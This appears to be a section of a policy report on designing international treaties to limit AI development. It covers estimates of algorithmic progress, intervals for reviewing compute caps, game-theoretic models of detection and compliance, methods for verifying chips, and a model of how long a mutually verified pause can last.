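### Measuring the pace of progress

Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress by choosing a level of capability and tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Few leading developers disclose their training compute, so a trend may be based on a handful of models. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's review, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out about a month later and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A year of progress at that pace would cut the compute needed by a factor of 244 million.

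Even careful estimates differ greatly on how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold fall each year among models from 2023 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers a fall of about 3.5-fold a year from the length of tasks that models can complete.

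Part of the measured progress comes from distillation, which makes an existing capability cheaper to copy but does not take developers beyond the strongest model they already have. Rates of progress that include distillation are useful for judging how soon a small, hidden project could reproduce today's systems, but they may exaggerate how fast the frontier would advance under a cap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore also looks at how much capability rises when training compute stays about the same, which is closer to what a treaty designer needs to know.

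Growth in the size of training runs has been another large source of progress, and a cap would stop it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates 3.5-fold a year, based on a line fitted to 12 leading models released or expected between 2012 and 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of tasks. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and see which tasks a model can complete. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR's earlier figure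 for the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months. The 3.6 months here matches the value of d above only by coincidence, since this figure describes longer tasks and d describes cheaper training.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and larger training runs for the rest. If that share still applied, and a cap froze training compute without slowing algorithmic progress, time horizons would double about every eight months instead of every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon would still grow to more than 200 hours in two years.

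The pace of progress can also change suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores for how well its models predict a fixed set of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. An improvement of 0.05 would have taken more than two years at the old pace but takes less than four months at the new one, so a review timetable based on the earlier trend would already be badly out of date.

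### Would progress slow if large training runs stopped?

Some algorithmic improvements save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such improvements. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. In small experiments, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

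If this explanation is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from using a few ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap would end those gains. Tadepalli calculates that improvements that did not depend on scale raised efficiency by only about 9 percent a year. At that rate, a fixed cap would loosen by a factor of about 1.6 in five years, instead of 100,000. New inventions as important as the transformer would add to this, but they may also need large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

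The low figure could easily be wrong, however. The experiments behind it used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23. They took their estimate of the effect of better training data from earlier work and left out improvements made after pretraining. Epoch AI argues in its review that better data has driven much of the recent progress. Part of its evidence is that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap on compute.

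AI systems that do research could also keep progress going under a treaty that capped only training, since it would let them keep working. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR found that in October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that extra computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. But Anthropic could still run large experiments, so the findings don't establish what would happen without them.

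Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed human staff. Progress accelerates indefinitely in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. The outcome depends mostly on how quickly the computing power needed to run AI falls. At his central estimates, the acceleration would not continue indefinitely if the efficiency gain from each doubling of research effort were about 6 percent smaller. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is what the two sides disagree about.

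A drafter should expect a cap to slow algorithmic progress somewhat, but planning on 9 percent a year would be reckless. Restricting research as well as training would reduce the uncertainty. The two restrictions also support each other, since Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will not work without limits on compute.

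### How often to review the limits

Frequent reviews keep a treaty's limits up to date, but each one takes diplomatic effort and may reopen old quarrels. In 1987, the economists Milton Harris and Bengt Holmström studied a similar trade-off in private contracts. As Harstad summarises their result, a contract should have a shorter term when the future is more uncertain and a longer one when rewriting it costs more.

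A simple calculation based on that trade-off gives a review interval. Let the error in a cap be the number of doublings by which it has become too loose or too tight, and suppose that an error of x causes harm of (c/2)x² a year. If unpredictable changes add σ² to the variance of the error each year, the expected harm t years after a review is cσ²t/2 a year. Averaged over an interval of T years, this comes to cσ²T/4. Each renegotiation costs F, or F/T a year, so the average yearly cost is

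F/T + cσ²T/4.

Setting the derivative, −F/T² + cσ²/4, to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

T = 2√(F/(cσ²)).

Suppose that an error of one doubling does harm of 1 a year (so c is 2), a renegotiation costs 2, and σ is one doubling. The best interval is two years. If σ rises to two doublings, the best interval falls to one year. Reviewing twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the average cost by only 25 percent, so the interval doesn't need to be precise.

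The formula accounts for surprises but not for expected progress. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year and the cap stays fixed between reviews, the cap becomes too loose by another 3.3 doublings each year. This adds c × 3.3² × T²/6 to the average cost and shortens the best interval in the example from two years to about seven and a half months. A treaty that automatically lowered its cap by the expected amount could return to two-year reviews.

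The calculation also treats errors in either direction as equally harmful, so a government worried about catastrophe would want more frequent reviews than it implies, or a cap that started stricter than necessary. It leaves out the hold-up problem, which makes frequent bargaining more burdensome than the diplomats' time alone would suggest, and it assumes that every review succeeds.

The formula handles sudden breakthroughs badly because they can happen between reviews. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, if AI does for that research what it has recently done for mathematics. Besides regular reviews, a treaty could provide for an emergency review when measured progress exceeds an agreed rate.

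### Ways to change the numbers

With scheduled renegotiation, governments decide every change themselves. They can weigh new dangers, new benefits and the latest inspection findings, and none is bound by a limit it did not accept. But the talks can deadlock, and when a fixed cap loosens with time, a state that wants weaker limits only has to prolong them. The MIRI draft's review conferences are three years apart, long enough for its cap to loosen 1,000-fold at a rate of tenfold a year, unless its research bans slow progress or its council acts sooner.

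A formula written into the treaty avoids this because the cap changes without another agreement. The simplest formula might lower the cap by 90 percent a year. After two years, that cap would be 25 times too tight if the compute needed had fallen by only half each year, and 25 times too loose if it had fallen 50-fold each year. Both rates lie at the edges of Epoch AI's 80 percent range, so errors of this size would not be surprising.

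The formula could instead follow measured progress. Harstad's survey shows that, in theory, if countries can verify the shocks that affect them, they can write caps that respond to each shock, and uncertainty no longer gives them a reason to end the agreement. Countries that can see the shocks but cannot prove them to one another may have to renegotiate. AI is closer to that case, because companies keep most of the data needed to measure algorithmic progress secret. A formula that simply extended the latest change in training compute would have set absurd limits after GPT-5 and Grok 4.

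Other indexes fail in different ways. Loss has a floor above zero because part of any text is impossible to predict, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. A treaty that let loss fall by the same amount every year would therefore become more permissive over time. Time horizons follow useful abilities more closely, but the tests become expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

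A technical body could use several measures at once and correct obvious mistakes. Governments could let it change thresholds within agreed bounds, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals can tighten existing controls without ratifying a new treaty. The body could act within weeks of a breakthrough if its members had access to what companies knew.

That access also creates problems. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, and METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Rival governments would find it much harder to accept such a judgement, particularly if it cost them billions of dollars in idle chips. Many of the people qualified to serve on the body would have worked for the companies it regulated, or would hope to, and states would try to place loyal experts on it. Even if the experts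 were honest and had sound reasons, a government that had agreed to a cap of 10^24 operations might leave if they lowered it to 10^22.

Giving each major power a veto would ensure that none was bound by a change without its consent, but it would bring back the risk of deadlock. A better compromise is to let the cap fall automatically at a cautious rate, let the technical body correct that rate within a fixed range, and require governments to approve any larger correction. If the United States and China disagreed, the cap would keep falling while they negotiated. The range would have to be wide because the estimates are so far apart, and states would have to accept this when they signed. They would also need to agree on the smallest training run that inspectors can reliably detect, because lowering the cap below that point would restrain only those who chose to comply.

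## Matching ambition to what can be enforced

Inspectors may have only a small chance of catching a violation in any one year, even for training runs large enough to detect. That chance limits how much restraint states can expect from each other.

### How much restraint monitoring can support

Harstad works out the limit in a model of m states that repeatedly choose how much effort to put into a common goal, such as cutting emissions. In an AI treaty, effort could be the amount of frontier training a state gives up. If every member makes effort x, each pays bx²/2 a year and gains c from each unit of effort by each other member. Its net yearly benefit is

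v = c(m − 1)x − bx²/2.

A state that cheats for a year makes no effort and saves bx²/2. The others notice with probability q, and if they do, cooperation ends for good. With δ again the yearly discount factor, the earlier compliance condition becomes

bx²/2 ≤ q × δv/(1 − δ).

Substituting for v and solving for x gives the most effort the agreement can sustain:

x ≤ [2c(m − 1)/b] × δq/(1 − δ + δq).

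The effort level that is best for the members as a group is c(m − 1)/b. At that level, cheating for a year saves v, which equals the agreement's yearly benefit. If δ is 0.9, the agreement's future is worth nine years of that benefit, so a one-in-nine chance of losing that future is enough to deter cheating. In general, full effort requires q, the chance that cheating ends the agreement, to be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is about 11 percent here.

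| Chance of detecting a year of cheating | Most effort states will sustain, as a share of the best level | Benefit, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 30% |
| 2% | 31% | 52% |
| 5% | 62% | 86% |
| 10% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 11.1% or more | 100% | 100% |

If cheating had a 5 percent chance of being detected, a treaty requiring full effort would fail because every member would do better by cheating. Members would comply with a treaty requiring 62 percent of that effort, and it would still bring most of the benefit.

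These figures are probably too reassuring for AI. In Harstad's model, a state that cheats gains only what it saves by not making the effort. If a secret project also brought a lasting lead, a year of cheating might be worth five years of the agreement, and full effort would then require a 56 percent chance of detection. If a year of cheating were worth more than nine years of the agreement, even certain detection would not be enough. The benefits may also rise less smoothly with effort than they do in the table. If AI becomes dangerous abruptly above some level of capability, 62 percent of the effort might prevent very little.

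Governments could not credibly threaten to end cooperation permanently, since they would all gain from negotiating again. Full effort would require a 17 percent chance of detection if cooperation resumed after ten years, 27 percent if it resumed after five, and 58 percent if it resumed after two. Shorter punishments do less damage after a false alarm, but they need better monitoring.

### Why a known final year is a problem

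As explained earlier, a treaty with a known end date can unravel from its last year back to its first. Even perfect monitoring would not prevent this, because a state caught cheating in the last year has no future cooperation to lose.

Uncertainty about the end date preserves part of the threat. If states thought that cooperation had a 10 percent chance of ending each year whatever they did, they would act as if δ were 0.81 instead of 0.9. Full effort would then require a 23 percent chance of detection, which is harder to achieve but may still be possible. Renewal rules can help by ensuring that no year is certain to be the last. In an assurance game, the agreement need not unravel, because each state prefers restraint even in the final year if it expects restraint from the other.

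### Does good compliance mean good treaties?

Political scientists disagree about how much enforcement treaties need. In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states usually keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. They attributed most violations to unclear rules, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes beyond a government's control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

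Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but think this is often because the treaties require little of them. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. In their model of trade treaties, a punishment lasting two periods can sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

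Their examples include SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. They also note that most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, stronger punishments accompanied deeper commitments. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation against rule-breakers unless its members unanimously object, whereas under the earlier system the accused country could veto it.

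Both sides can cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success. Regulators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Better transparency clearly helped, but Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship that broke the rules, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The example supports limiting chips and data centres, which inspectors can see, even when the real concern is what AI systems can do.

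The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can directly measure how tempted states are to cheat. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some arms treaties of the late Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, but they doubt that these treaties show much because the Soviet system was collapsing. A cap that stopped frontier training runs from growing would be deep by their definition, so states' compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that they would obey it. The causes of noncompliance that Chayes and Chayes identify would also matter. A government might not know about every chip cluster on its territory, and a company might honestly miscount its operations. A treaty would need a way to distinguish such mistakes from cheating before anyone retaliated.

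James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) adds that when states expect a long relationship and care about the future, they are easier to deter from cheating but have more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose one draft of a permanent treaty gives a state 1 unit more benefit a year than another. With a discount factor of 0.5, the difference is worth 2 units in total, but with 0.9 it is worth 10. A long AI treaty could therefore be easier to enforce but take longer to negotiate. A shorter one would lower the stakes of each negotiation but make the hold-up problem worse.

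### When inspections reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often refuse better monitoring, even when it would allow deeper limits. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but what inspectors learn may also help their own government win a war or an arms race. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if some level of access is revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other. In the paper's model, if inspections gave away nothing else of military value, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

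Iraq shows that a state may obstruct inspections even after it has stopped the activity they are meant to detect. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the office that had concealed them was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq therefore obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

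Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. In their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to allow inspections while protecting some military secrets. They dropped an American proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections and chose more limited access. At a missile factory, a sensor would detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

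States can also exaggerate the danger of inspections. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military had opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how many objections to inspecting AI facilities had similar motives.

The trade-off looks severe for AI, which Coe and Vaynman do not discuss. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty of controlling military technology without giving up valuable civilian uses. A data centre may serve both businesses and the armed forces, so inspectors could learn the secrets of both. They would also learn the layout of sites that their own government might later want to sabotage.

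Access to model weights would be even more dangerous. Weights are the numbers that store what a model learned during training, and anyone who copied them could run the model, whereas seeing a missile does not give an inspector the use of one. An AI treaty would therefore do better to rely on equivalents of the missile sensor, such as measurements of a site's electricity use or network traffic that do not expose the weights. International inspectors could also reduce the risk if both sides believed that neither had infiltrated the team.

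### What inspectors can check now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor chips or enforce limits on them. The methods most useful for a treaty between rivals are among the least developed.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' records, basic electricity monitoring, trade data |
| Near term | Chip registers, software that checks a chip's location |
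| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant meters in chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval |

Inspection methods available now may fail against a government determined to evade them. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when data centre operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against deception. Ansari found no published estimate of how often electricity monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

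Limits on what a model can do are harder to check than limits on chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors could tell missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Experts have no comparably accepted way to establish that an AI system is safe before it causes harm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, but ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits, so a treaty designer could not use the ranking to put a number on q.

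Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are manageable, at least technically, but finding hidden chips becomes very difficult as the forbidden projects get smaller. Sites equivalent to 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable, but only if nobody is trying to hide them. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

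A stricter cap is harder to enforce because smaller sites can break it. At the speed assumed earlier for the MIRI draft's hardware rule, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in a little over a day, but would need nearly four months for a run of 10^26. Searching for large hidden sites would therefore do little to enforce a cap of 10^24, which would depend much more on tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

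*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) emphasises combining methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses. If three independent methods each had a 5 percent chance of catching a year of cheating, their combined chance would be 14 percent, which is more than the basic model requires for full effort. But combining them would help much less if the same deception could defeat all three.

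### What would follow a violation

Detection deters states only if they expect a response. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding effectively to those it knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what would happen after inspectors detected a violation of an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest economic sanctions, visa bans and controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

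Export controls are probably the most realistic way to punish smaller countries, because few companies make the essential equipment. They are less useful between the two leading powers, the United States and China. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them would have limited effect. It could instead allow more sales while China complied and stop them after a violation. China has less control over the supply of advanced chips, so its strongest response to an American violation might be to resume AI development.

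Off-switches in chips could act faster, but Ansari expects many states to refuse to let anyone disable their chips remotely. Broader trade sanctions are available now, but they would also hurt the countries that imposed them. Chayes and Chayes warned that retaliation could set off a long series of counter-retaliations. Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment need not match the offence, as long as the violator loses more than it gained.

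An AI treaty could combine these views by giving a suspected violator a short time to explain or correct the problem before it lost access to chips. If the violation continued, other members could suspend their own limits. The timetable would have to be much shorter than the World Trade Organization's, which allowed panels up to 18 months to settle a dispute. Eighteen months is more than twice the average seven-month lag between Chinese and American models.

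### Starting with what inspectors can check

These limits on verification favour starting with registers of chips, inspections of large declared data centres, and a fairly high cap on training. States could tighten the cap as they gained confidence in the inspections. In a Cold War precedent given by Coe and Vaynman, talks on a nuclear freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had made it easier for each side to monitor the other. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that could later support a broader agreement.

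The strongest objection is that this could take too long. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even the faster schedule takes five and a half years. If algorithms keep improving at the tenfold yearly rate discussed earlier, hidden projects could be much smaller by then. Chip manufacturing might also spread to more companies and countries, making new chips harder to track. Meanwhile, governments could see excellent compliance with a shallow treaty and conclude that they had done enough.

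States could move faster by allowing more intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that isn't ready. Such access would make the security problem worse, since inspectors would see more. Switching chips off and checking that they stayed off would reveal less, because inspectors would not need to know what the chips had been running.

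A stricter limit can be easier to check at known sites, but it also makes a hidden site more valuable because the cheating state's rivals have stopped. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons: an agreement that lets a state keep 100 needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few secret weapons would matter less.

How quickly to tighten the limits depends on when dangerous systems are likely to arrive. Governments that expect them in ten years have time to develop better inspection methods, while those that expect them in two or three may have to accept intrusive inspections and a greater risk of undetected cheating. Gan's simulation also suggests that monitoring could protect a full pause for only a limited time. On either timeline, the first treaty could set dates for stricter limits so that states would not have to negotiate each step from scratch.

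## Checking how long a verified pause can hold

A pause in AI development can get harder to keep even if both states obey it. If they keep buying chips, a state that cheats in the third year has far more computing power than it had in the first, so its rival has less time to notice and respond. Gan estimates how much risk a pause removes and also calculates when this growth in computing power would make a voluntary agreement unworkable. In his main example, the agreement holds until month 18.9.

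### Catch-up time

Catch-up time is how long a state that is behind would need to reach its rival's level if the rival stood still. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that reach it from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Let a be the monthly progress from its own research, L the gap in capability, and f the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a stays constant, the catch-up time after the leader stops is

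T = (1/f) × ln(1 + fL/a).

Suppose diffusion closes 10 percent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research closes another 2.5 percent of the original gap. While both states advance at the same speed, the follower is eight months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 16 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

Gan's follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. A leader that paused alone could therefore wait a year before the follower overtook it. For a longer pause, the follower would have to stop too.

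When both states pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it in secret shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that each state's compute keeps doubling every six months and that research speed doubles when compute quadruples. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. In the simple example, doubling the follower's own research speed cuts its catch-up time from 16 months to 11. In Gan's full model, where AI also speeds up research as it improves, the catch-up time falls from 12 months for a project that starts on the first day to 8.61 months for one that starts after a year and 5.74 months after two.

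Inspectors therefore need to find violations faster as a treaty goes on. A one-year deadline for finding them would be good enough on the first day. If a state started cheating in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the state would have taken the lead more than a month before they found out.

The time available for a useful response, which Gan calls the response window, is the catch-up time minus the time the other state needs to restart its own programme. His main example assumes an immediate restart.

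### What each state gains and risks

Gan gives each state a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for sole strategic control, which the two states share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These assumptions produce four payoffs:

- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
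- A state that breaks out successfully gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A state that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This is another prisoners' dilemma, since each state would do best by advancing alone.

The leader first proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two states race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If inspectors catch one state advancing within the response window, the other restarts its programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If inspectors find nothing in time, the cheating state gets a payoff of 3.2.

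### Enough monitoring, at a price both will pay

Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a secret project, and w the response window in months. The chance that the project escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw). A state complies if pausing pays at least as much as the gamble of cheating:

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or mw ≥ 0.383. The required monitoring is therefore at least 0.383/w, which rises as the window shrinks.

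Neither state will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month, which also limits the agreement. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each state than racing, and monitoring at a rate of m findings a month reduces that advantage by 27m.

An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating does not exceed this maximum. The shortest window that allows an agreement is 0.383 ÷ (1.5/27) = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which reviewers could find the pause still worth keeping.

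| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but their work would cost so much that both states would rather race and get 1.0.

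A state that is deterred in this sense could still have a good chance of succeeding if it tried a breakout anyway. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret project in time. The most monitoring that both states would pay for raises this to only 49 percent. Cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.192 findings a month, more than three times that maximum. A government worried about a reckless or badly informed rival would want the extra protection, but in this example the rival would not share the cost.

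Even a pause that passes both tests may not happen. If each state expects the other to race, racing is still the best choice for both.

### What moves the date

Of the changes below, cheaper monitoring makes the largest difference. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would shrink to 3.45 months and the agreement could last until month 31.8. After that, the proposed 36-month pause would end before a secret project could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would never agree to pause.

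| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed, in months | Last date the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | Month 10.9 |
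| Both states do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 8.94 | Month 10.8 |
| Development without a pause would take 36 months instead of 18 | 6.89 | Month 19.1 |

Each month a state takes to restart paused work shortens the agreement by about four months. If governments had to argue over the evidence, recall staff and bring chips out of storage before responding, they could easily take two months. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as proof would save some of that time.

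Requiring safety research can also lengthen a pause. In the basic model, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Gan considers a treaty that requires both to do the same safety research and lets inspectors check it. In his simulation, this cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying that cut to the payoffs lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting and both states are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the pause can last until month 25.5. The requirement would extend the pause as long as checking the research raised the cost of monitoring by no more than 27 percent.

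The 32 percent cut comes from the simulation, but it applies to a 10 percent figure that Gan chose for the game. The result shows that shared safety work could add months to an agreement, though it is weak evidence for any particular number of months.

The leader could also try to slow the follower. Halving the rate at which ideas spread would lengthen the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. Better protection of algorithms might therefore make a pause easier to keep, but the follower could see this as another attempt to hold it back.

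### Rivals that are nearly equal

A pause between similar rivals is harder to maintain. Gan keeps the follower six months behind but lets it rely more on its own research and less on ideas that diffuse from the leader. When diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, the pause can hold only until month 8.0, and at 41 percent only until month 2.5. A follower that gets nothing from diffusion catches up in six months or less, and the states cannot agree to pause.

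The United States and China may be closer in research speed than the leader and follower in the main example. That follower does its own research only 13 percent as fast as the leader would at the same level, a speed the leader could reach with 1.7 percent of its compute. If research speed followed Gan's square-root rule, the sevenfold gap in computing power described earlier would let China do its own research about 37 percent as fast, and the pause could hold for between two and a half and eight months. This comparison is rough because neither country puts all its chips into one programme and Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

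If the rivals are exactly level, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, so the response window is zero unless a small lead is harmless. Gan therefore considers how large a lead must be to be decisive, measuring it as the progress a full-speed programme would make in a given number of months from the start. If six months of progress is decisive, no pause can hold. If it takes nine months of progress, a pause can hold until month 5.7. If it takes 12 months, a pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, which is all the development the model covers, until month 22.8.

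The main example also assumes that a secret project by the leader would always need 12 months to become decisive. If growing compute shortens that time as well, the leader's temptation to cheat becomes the limiting factor, and the pause can hold only until month 12.4 instead of month 18.9. The follower would then have good reason to insist on inspecting the leader as closely as the leader inspects the follower.

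### When the threat to restart is empty

In the main example, a state that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. Gan also tries the much higher risks from his simulation, in which a race starting at the beginning of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Restarting would then give 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting would never give less than zero. The leader would rather let the follower get ahead, and no amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows this.

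Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat of racing becomes credible after 6.1 months in Gan's simulation. That threat can then sustain the agreement until month 10.4, when the response window becomes too short. For the first six months, the states would need another reason to comply, such as economic sanctions that neither would hesitate to use.

A lower risk of catastrophe does not always let a pause hold longer. If development without a pause carried a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the threat would be credible from the first day, but the states would gain so little from pausing that the agreement could hold for only 0.1 months. Even at half the monitoring cost, it could hold for only 5.3 months.

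In the main example, raising the risk of a race from 40 to 50 percent, with every other input unchanged, makes cooperation more valuable but shortens the critical window from 6.9 months to 4.9. Above about 53 percent, neither state would restart, so the agreement loses its protection altogether. Governments would find it hard to tell whether the risk was above or below that level.

### A five-year pause between equals

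Plan A would pause development from 2035 to 2040. Gan does not calculate whether two equal states could keep a pause for that long, but his formula can be used to test this. The figures below extend his model and are not results from his paper. They are based on his payoffs and monitoring cost, and on the assumption that a lead is decisive when it equals the progress a full-speed programme would make in the first 12 months.

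Let γ be the monthly growth rate of research speed, d the month in which a secret project starts, and τ the number of months it needs to gain a decisive lead. Then

e^(γd) × (e^(γτ) − 1)/γ = 17.3.

The left-hand side is the amount of research the project does in τ months, measured in months of work at the speed possible on the first day of the pause. The right-hand side is the amount needed, which is more than 12 because a programme whose research speed doubles over a year does as much in that year as it would in 17.3 months at its initial speed.

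For the pause to hold, τ must stay at or above the critical window of 6.89 months until month 53.1. After that, fewer than 6.89 months remain before the scheduled restart, too few for a secret project to succeed first. Solving for γ gives a maximum growth in research speed of about 1.63 percent a month. Because research speed grows half as fast as compute, compute must take at least 21.3 months to double.

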